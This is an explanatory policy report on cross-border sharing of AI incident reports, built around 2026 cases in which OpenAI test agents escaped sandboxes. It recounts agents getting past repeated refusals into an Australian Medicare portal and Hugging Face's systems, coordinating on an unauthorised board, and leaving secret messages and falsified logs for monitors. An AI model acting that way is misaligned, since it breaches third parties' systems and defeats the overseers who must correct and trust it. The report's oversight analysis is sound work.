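# Sharing AI incident reports between governments

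## What pooling incident reports means and why governments want it

When an AI system harms people or breaks into someone's computers, one government may hear of it while others do not. Sharing AI incident reports means that governments agree on a way to tell one another about such incidents, so that each can protect itself or avoid the same failure. Civil aviation has worked on this principle for decades, and national cyber-security teams routinely warn each other about intrusions. For AI, there are mostly just proposals so far. Many more appeared in the second half of 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision) broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests by their developers.

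An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, or an actual breach of someone's systems or rights. A near miss is an event that could plausibly have had such a result but did not, such as when an AI agent tries to break out of its test environment and is stopped. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes longer definitions along similar lines. Governments worry most about events involving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which only a few developers make. A pool is a standing arrangement, rather than a one-time exchange, in which several governments contribute incident reports and may use each other's.

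### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had an agent research medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to reach unpublished data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got past the blocks protecting the files behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that the government released in November, puts the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. Other accounts give 18 June, which was still the date in America.

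The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal holds only aggregate figures on health care use, with no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but said the agent had read parts of internal program files and written a small test file to the server. The event counts as an AI incident even if nobody lost private data, because a breach of someone's systems is enough.

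OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Four weeks later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cyber-security tips from the public. The email came 84 days after the break-in by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, or 83 days if both dates are in Australian time. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

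The warning then moved slowly through the government. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and opened the email on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact as low, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency) at 5.26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute (the government body set up to test advanced AI models) learned of it on 19 September. That afternoon a member of the responsible minister's staff had asked by text message whether the agency had brought in the institute. The agency's security chief replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on the cyber side.

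The "low" grade was fair for the data exposed, but it didn't reflect the behaviour of the agent, which met repeated refusals and found a way round them. That behaviour made the event serious enough for Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to announce it in New York during the UN General Assembly and to set up a task force. Ordinary cyber-security scales don't grade an agent's behaviour, which may be part of the reason the AI specialists heard about the incident so late.

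On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company now notifies affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. He also said he had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

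### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI found the Australian breach because another breach had prompted it to check its records. In a technical report in August 2026, OpenAI described how agents built on its models escaped a closed environment for testing their hacking ability and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent researchers to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July the two companies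 compared the credentials each had found and saw that they were probably investigating the same event.

For four days, the victim and the source each knew only half of what had happened. Two American firms could combine what they knew with a few messages. When the two are in different countries, and the victim is a hospital or ministry that has never heard of the developer's tests, someone else has to make the comparison. This is one practical argument for pooling reports, separate from the question of which authorities OpenAI had a duty to tell.

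### What governments hope to get

Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, proposed a small voluntary pilot for AI incident reporting on 28 October at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. He argued that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes mostly from their developers, although the governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures (CNA, *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*). Many of those failures, he said, are near misses that may not trigger any existing duty to report (CNA; The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). He suggested following the example of aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes.

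Some twenty governments had already asked for something similar in a joint call in September. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* summarises the call as asking states to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign.

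Governments are also going to the companies directly. Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, said on 13 October that Singapore and several other countries had approached frontier developers for more transparency and early warning of threats (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026). Such a request may well be quicker than a treaty, but it gets a country only what the company agrees to send, and it does not help other countries that the company has not informed.

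### Three jobs for a pool

"Sharing" covers three different jobs in these proposals, and a report written for one of them serves the others badly.

| Job | Speed | Detail | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alert | Hours | A few facts: which system, what to look for, whom to call | Tight until the victims have closed the hole |
| Learning from failures | Weeks or months | A full account of causes; the victim's name seldom matters | Loose, since more readers mean more prevention |
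| Counting and verifying | Regular intervals | Little on each event, but every event, with evidence that an outsider can check | Totals open, evidence restricted |

OpenAI's conduct in August and September is what one would expect from a company that holds an alert to the standard of a learning report, which should explain causes and so needs validated facts. Services Australia needed to know only that its portal had a hole, and it took the site offline the day its staff confirmed this. Faster warnings have a drawback, because half-checked ones look like hoaxes, and the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, acknowledged that the public mailbox attracted plenty of those. A named contact on each side would probably have saved more time than a faster email to the same address. Secrecy also mattered, and Services Australia's security chief planned to seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing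 until both sides were ready.

Learning depends heavily on near misses, and the Hugging Face breach followed several earlier incidents. OpenAI reported that on 8 May an agent in a training run, unable to finish its task without the internet, tried to force a way out through the software that supplied its tools, and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity in the test environment, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. A report of the 8 May attempt would have been useful to another developer running similar tests in June, even though the attempt had no victim. The comparison with aviation fits this kind of learning, but it is much less useful for alerts, which recipients must act on before anyone has finished an investigation.

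A government that counts incidents from what companies publish will get the wrong number. On 16 September, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six cases. Tom's Hardware noticed that the Medicare breach did not appear to be among them. Under the framework, cases that affect a third party follow a slower track. There may be a good security reason for that, but it means that the cases of most interest to a foreign government are published last.

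Verifying a report is harder still. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's investigation, with access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published text, and METR did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had affected judgement calls in the drafting. Its findings are therefore fairly strong evidence of how the agents behaved, but METR did not audit how OpenAI handled the incident, which is what a government checking another government's report would most want.

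### The chain from event to lesson

A report has to go through several steps before it can help anyone abroad. A company or a user notices an event and reports it to a receiving authority, the national body that collects such reports. The authority shares the report with other governments, someone analyses it, and the lessons go back to people who can act on them.

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents got into outside systems. Organizations don't always detect these intrusions. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, but the Australian government failed to detect the agent in the Medicare portal, and Albanese told the investigators to find out why. The European Union and some American states have passed laws requiring developers to report incidents to an authority, and Australia is considering whether to regulate further.

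In the Medicare case, communication broke down between the company and the authority. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days, nobody seems to have known about it. For at least 29, OpenAI had a record of the incident and Australia did not. The last five passed between the email and the shutdown. The longest delay was in noticing the break-in, which better monitoring might shorten but no rule can eliminate. The 29 days were a choice, and a clear duty to report, with a deadline and a designated contact, would have removed most of them. Delay inside the government did less harm to the portal, but it kept the AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to analyse the agent's behaviour, out of the matter for nine days.

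The case shows little about whether Australia could have warned other countries in time. Information Age's timeline for 10 to 19 September records communication among Australian agencies, ministers and OpenAI, but no message to a foreign government. A warning would have given officials who ran similar public data portals elsewhere a reason to check their logs.

Developers mostly control the analysis of AI incidents. They investigate their own incidents, and METR gained access by invitation. METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Others learn the lessons when a company publishes them. OpenAI's technical report is detailed and candid in places, and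 any government can read it, but OpenAI decided what went into it and when it came out.

The gap is in the middle, where reports would pass from one government to another. As of late 2026, no operating government-to-government pool of AI incident reports has come to light, though one may exist. Cyber and intelligence agencies share a good deal in confidence, and one government could warn another about a runaway AI agent in an ordinary cyber report without anyone calling it an AI incident.

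Two publicly known initiatives come closest to pooling incident reports between governments. Singapore's pilot is still a proposal, with expert-level talks to follow and no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The United States and China agreed after their leaders' summit in late September to set up a channel for dangerous AI incidents. A report on the two leaders' November meeting by the American state broadcaster VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, dealt with military decisions and gave no sign that the channel was in use. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its major developers to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree, he said,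 on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

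## One incident, many governments: reporting duties and the report-once idea

Few jurisdictions have the domestic rules that Triolo described, and the existing ones differ on who must report, which incidents count and how long the reporter has. Some require a report from the developer whose model caused the incident, while others require one from the organisation that suffered the breach, which may not know that an AI agent was involved.

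### Who must report, and by when

The European Union places the broadest duty on developers. Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly meaning frontier models. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for such models, and where appropriate to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

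The deadlines come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document of July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta declined when it came out. Signatories must file a first report within two to fifteen days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. The Code also sets a separate deadline for serious cyber-security breaches, although the act's definition doesn't mention them. After the first report, signatories must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing. Fines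 for failing to report can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Article 73 will separately require makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

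California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* sets out. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorization, and death or injury follows;
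- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury follows;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The California bill gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the threat is imminent, according to the Legislature's analysis. The law firm O'Melveny says large developers risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

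New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and amendments have brought its definitions close to California's. Illinois has followed with a law best known for requiring outside safety audits (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

China's rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, require much faster reporting, but they apply to operators of networks in China. Operators must report an incident once it is "relatively major", for example when the personal data of more than a million people leak or direct losses exceed 5 million yuan. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a foreign company, the developer might not have to report it, because its own network would be unharmed.

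No federal law or regulation in the United States requires AI developers to report safety incidents. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, who make this point in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, add that bills on incident reporting and the oversight of advanced models have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to notify regulators. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the Trump administration's official term for AI, is developing ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and hacks. It is not a regulator, so it is unclear whether it could compel anyone to report.

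| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Notification threshold | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights rules | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, to the AI Office | The same, plus serious cyber-security breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cyber-security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
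| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to OES | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some cases of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Close to California's | 72 hours |
| China's cyber-incident rules | Operators of networks in China, to cyberspace, sector or police authorities | "Relatively major" incidents and worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |
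| US federal law | No duty on AI developers | None | None |

### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face breach. On 23 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received OpenAI's notification (Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). The Code's five-day deadline was 25 July. Commission officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

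OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the portal had belonged to a European government and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI should have told the AI Office by 17 August under the same deadline, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.

It is less clear whether the law obliged OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, say the act therefore does not cover such tests. A Commission official disagrees, according to Stegmüller's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, though the Commission had not found an infringement when that article was published. Two models were involved in the breach, and the exemption fits the unreleased one better than GPT-5.6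 Sol. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which arguably includes an agent operating on a real company's servers, even if its developer never meant it to get there.

The severity of the harm is also debatable. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, which is not obviously serious harm to property. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) nonetheless conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable, but warn that future breaches may not be.

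Companies already seem to be using this leeway. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). The company said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws in RubyGems. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

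Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident to the Commission. Between May and July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems made 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a German site for developers, and used it as a message board. Asked about it on 7 September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026)). On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have meant the July notification about Hugging Face.

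The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives an incorrect or incomplete answer risks a fine. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the office decided that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. The office can therefore get more information than the first report contains, if it knows there is something to ask about.

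California received no mandatory report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". His reasoning is clear for the first three kinds of incident in SB 53, since nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear for the fourth kind, which involves deception. METR's investigators found that some agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deception. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply. But METR published those findings 16 days after Snow spoke. OES later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

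Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first official evidence will come from OES's annual report on critical safety incidents, due to the legislature on 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's public-nuisance and unfair-competition laws (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents of lost control but told investigators of more than 80, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim, and not all of the 80-plus incidents were successful attacks.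 OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the figures are right, the state learned far more by investigating than it would have through its reporting law.

### What GovAI concludes

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara uses the Hugging Face case to test American state rules and European rules. Kara concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that outsiders investigate them or that the industry learns from them. The public learned of the recent cases from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. Even in Europe, where OpenAI did notify the authorities, the rules do not require an independent investigation or regular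 sharing of lessons with other developers.

Two of Kara's seven recommendations concern the threshold for reporting. He wants reporting duties to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change would settle the European argument about testing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) had already counted near misses as incidents, while noting that no definition had won general agreement. An office that receives a report of every failed escape attempt would need staff who can tell which ones matter.

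Kara also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on which data developers must preserve, and trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan their fixes, and someone would have to check that they carried them out. He also asks for more reliable attribution, or ways to tell whose agent did something. This would matter a great deal to a foreign victim, who usually sees only an unfamiliar login.

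### An invented case: three countries, one agent

Suppose a Californian developer tests an agent on long research tasks. The developer has signed the EU Code and is large enough to fall under every rule in the table that covers developers. On 1 March 2027 the agent leaves its test environment and enters the systems of a public hospital in France, an electricity distributor in Australia and a small software firm in Singapore. It reads patients' appointment lists, maps of the power network and some source code, but causes no damage or injuries.

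On 4 March the hospital notices a login it cannot explain. On 20 March the developer, checking old logs, finds all three intrusions. The Australian and Singaporean victims notice nothing. The clocks then run as follows, assuming that the French breach is serious enough to count and that France applies the EU's NIS2 directive on cyber-security in full:

- **The hospital, for the cyber intrusion.** It owes the French cyber-security agency, ANSSI, an early warning by 5 March, a fuller notification by 7 March and a final report a month after that. The early warning must state whether the hospital suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected.
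- **The hospital, for the patient data.** It owes the French data-protection authority, CNIL, a notification by 7 March, covering the kind of data, the approximate number of patients and the likely consequences.
- **The developer, in Europe.** It owes the AI Office a first report by 25 March, if it accepts that the test falls under the AI Act. The form asks for dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response.
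- **The developer, in the United States.** New York's clock would end on 23 March and California's on 4 April, but with no death, injury or catastrophic damage it probably owes neither state a report. California's form would ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. There is no federal form.
- **The Australian distributor.** Its deadline is 72 hours after it becomes aware of the intrusion, or 12 if the effect on the service is significant. It reports to the Australian Signals Directorate. As it has noticed nothing, no clock has started.
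- **The Singaporean firm.** Singapore gives owners of critical information infrastructure two hours, and companies that lose personal data on a large scale three days from assessing the breach. The firm is neither, so it would owe nothing even if it found the agent's traces.

These duties leave important gaps. The hospital may never find out that its intruder was an AI agent, in which case it can't report that. None of the reporting rules above requires the developer to tell the hospital, the distributor or the software firm that the agent was in their systems, although fear of lawsuits might lead it to do so. It is debatable whether the developer's European report has to mention the two victims outside Europe. From 25 March, different offices hold the hospital's report on the damage and the developer's report on the cause, and there is no guarantee that anyone will compare them. Australia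 and Singapore may learn of the incident from the press, or from a European official who decides to call and has the legal power to share the report's contents.

Governments that place no reporting duty on developers can still ask them for reports. *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (Ng, 2026) reports that governments approached Anthropic and OpenAI in October, at a closed-door meeting alongside a cyber-security conference in Singapore, to ask for faster reporting when AI systems carry out cyberattacks and breaches. Kwon's statement that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately suggests that the pressure has had some effect. In the invented case, such notice would reach all three victims around 20 March, which no law in the table guarantees. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, also supports prompt notice. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting,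 and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* calls for timely notice to "the right sets of actors", but leaves the company to decide whether those include a small foreign government.

### Three ways to report once

If Australia and Singapore each passed its own reporting law, the developer would face two more deadlines and two more forms in the same week its engineers were trying to contain the agent. Companies already complain about overlapping rules. OpenAI and Meta gave SB 53 soft support but warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation, according to the United States Studies Centre. Report-once arrangements are meant to remove this duplication by letting one filing satisfy several authorities. The existing designs come from cyber-security and finance.

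**A single entry point** takes one filing and forwards it to every authority entitled to receive it. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, would run it, building on a platform that the agency was due to open in September 2026 for makers of digital products. The entry point would cover several laws, including NIS2, the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) and DORA, which governs the digital resilience of financial firms. Each law would still require its own information, but companies would enter it all in one place. The proposal would also extend the deadline for reporting personal-data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and require reports only for high-risk breaches. It has not been adopted, and companies could not use the entry point until well after adoption.

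In the invented case, the hospital would file one report instead of two and have an extra day to report on the patient data. The developer would still report separately because the plan does not include the AI Act. Adding the act would be the most useful change for AI incidents, since reports on the cause and the damage would then go to the same place. The plan would not directly benefit Australia or Singapore.

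With **a common format**, firms still file separate reports, but the reports look alike. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE has about a hundred fields, roughly half of them optional, in four groups: report details, incident details, impact, and closure. A firm can fill in a few at first and add the rest as it learns more. Adoption is voluntary, and each authority decides which fields it wants and when.

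With a format like FIRE, the French hospital and the Californian developer would describe the start time and the method of entry in the same terms, so a computer could flag the match. This might have saved a few days in the Hugging Face case, where the two companies had to compare credentials by hand. The format would need extra fields for AI, such as which model was running, what permissions it had and what task it was pursuing. The Australian distributor still wouldn't file a report, because it wouldn't know that anything had happened.

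**Recognition**, in which one authority accepts a report made under another's rules, already exists in limited forms. Under the AI Act, a bank that reports an incident under DORA must file an additional report on a high-risk AI system only for breaches of fundamental rights, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes. SB 53 allows OES to designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, after which a developer can comply with the federal rule instead. No such federal rule exists yet, though the Super Intelligence Force's work might eventually produce one.

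Recognition between countries would change the invented case the most. If Australia and Singapore obliged developers to report and accepted the European form, the developer could send one document to all three receiving authorities by 25 March. The Australian Signals Directorate could then warn the distributor, and Singapore could warn a firm that no current rule protects. Both countries would have to create the duty first, because accepting a foreign form achieves nothing if nobody has to send it. Recognition also wouldn't shorten the 19 days before the developer looked at its logs.

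### Objections and replies

A shared filing could end up covering only the incidents that every member requires to be reported. If the United States and the EU pooled only what both require, California's test would exclude the Hugging Face breach. A common format avoids this problem because the fields can be the same while each government sets its own trigger. The columnist in Independent Australia who proposes a near-miss register takes this approach within one country. Australia's AI Safety Institute would keep a single register, and each regulator would set the threshold for its own field. Recognition carries more of this risk, because an authority that accepts a foreign report also accepts the foreign decision about which events must be reported. It can protect itself by recognising only rules at least as strict as its own, as California does.

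A second worry is that one breach could expose every report. A database of recent incident reports would show attackers vulnerabilities that victims may not yet have fixed. Even CISA, the American cyber-security agency, was breached in January 2024, when hackers got into systems including a tool that held security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they took data. The entry point can reduce the risk by forwarding reports without storing them, and by holding back technical details until the victim has fixed the vulnerability. Filing separately with a dozen governments is also risky, because it creates a dozen copies, some of them in offices with weaker security than ENISA's. Still, a single store would be a much more attractive target than any one of the copies.

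Governments may also lose control over information about their own territory. A national agency that hears of incidents through a foreign agency depends on that agency's speed and judgement. Under SB 53, California may designate a federal rule that does not require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving reports altogether. An entry point that delivers reports to all authorities at once avoids this dependence, and each authority can keep its power to demand more from the company. For a country such as Singapore, which imposes no reporting duty on developers, even a second-hand report would be an improvement. The objection is stronger for the United States, where the largest developers are based and where federal agencies would no longer be the first to see reports of incidents at American companies.

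## What the G7 Hiroshima code asks developers to share

The G7 asked frontier developers to report serious incidents voluntarily almost two years before the EU began to require it. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU also taking part) started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit there in May 2023. On 30 October its leaders announced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers, the National Law Review reported. Its digital ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December. Legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa call it the first policy package of its kind that the G7's leaders have agreed on.

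### Action 4 and the clauses around it

The main provision on incidents is Action 4 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Developers should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" among themselves, and with industry, governments, civil society and academia. The information to share, "as appropriate", includes:

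- evaluation reports;
- information on security and safety risks;
- dangerous capabilities, whether the developer intended them or not;
- attempts by "AI actors" to get round safeguards.

The code asks developers to report relevant information to the public and share it with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". It also asks them to keep suitable records, set up or join bodies that work on common safety standards, and protect intellectual property when they report. The OECD defines "AI actors" as people and organisations, so the last item in the list refers to misuse by humans. An agent that breaks out of its test environment would come under unintended capabilities.

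Action 2 asks developers to watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, act on them, and keep records of incidents that others report. It also encourages them to reward outsiders who find weaknesses, for example through bug bounties. Action 2 would not have covered the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, because both came from internal tests. Action 1 covers testing before release. It recommends secure test environments and lists hacking ability and self-replication among the risks to examine, but it does not ask developers to tell anyone when a test goes wrong.

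That leaves Action 4, which is very broad. In September 2026 OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that its developer did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but acknowledged that agents posting messages on a dormant German wiki did not fit neatly into any of the European categories. The incident easily fits Action 4, which covers information on safety risks.

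Action 4 is broad but requires little of developers, because it does not define an incident, set a notification threshold or deadline, or name a recipient. It uses the word "appropriate" four times and leaves each developer to decide what it means. The code is not legally binding. The G7 presented it as guidance for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and left each jurisdiction to apply it in its own way. All eleven actions are addressed to organisations that develop AI, and none commits a government that receives an incident report to pass it to another government.

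Developers can endorse the code simply by issuing a statement. Inflection AI, an American start-up, declared its support in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* when the code came out, but it has never filed a report on how it applies the code. The OECD runs a questionnaire that provides firmer evidence of commitment.

### The OECD questionnaire

The G7 promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, it gave that job to the OECD, which tested a draft questionnaire that summer and launched the final version on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop AI could answer the questionnaire. Since 2026, the OECD has also invited responses from organisations that only use AI systems or supply them to others.

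The 2025 version, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions under seven headings, and eight of the questions mention incidents. Organisations explain how they identify incidents, whether outsiders can report them, and how they deal with them after a system's release. They answer yes or no on whether they use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to find risks. Three more questions cover whether they document their response to reported incidents, how they share information about incidents and misuse, and whether they tell other stakeholders and the public about incidents involving advanced systems.

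The questionnaire covers procedures and has no field for reporting an actual incident, with its date, victim, model and cause. A company could answer all 39 questions truthfully without disclosing that its agents had broken into foreign networks that year.

The publication rules would keep most incident reports out in any case. The OECD publishes every submission online in full, and organisations must leave out confidential, proprietary or otherwise sensitive information. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff verify that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not check the content.

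The OECD has two other projects with similar names or purposes. Its common reporting framework for incidents is a template for describing a single event. Its incident monitor collects press coverage. One entry in the monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), describes how Claude models got into the systems of three organisations between April and July 2026. An AI system wrote the summary, and the page carries a warning not to treat it as the official view of the OECD or its members. Anthropic did not file the entry, which is separate from the company's answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire.

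### Who has answered

Organisations had until 15 April 2025 to submit the first reports, and the OECD published 19 that month. It had 20 when it analysed them in September, and five more arrived before the end of the year. The OECD register listed another 35 reports for 2026 by 30 November, bringing the total to 60. Each year's list includes one American entry without a name. If both entries are Google's, sixteen organisations reported in both years. The 2025 entry very likely is, since OECD (2025) names Google among the companies whose answers it analysed.

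| | Reported for 2025 | Reported for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
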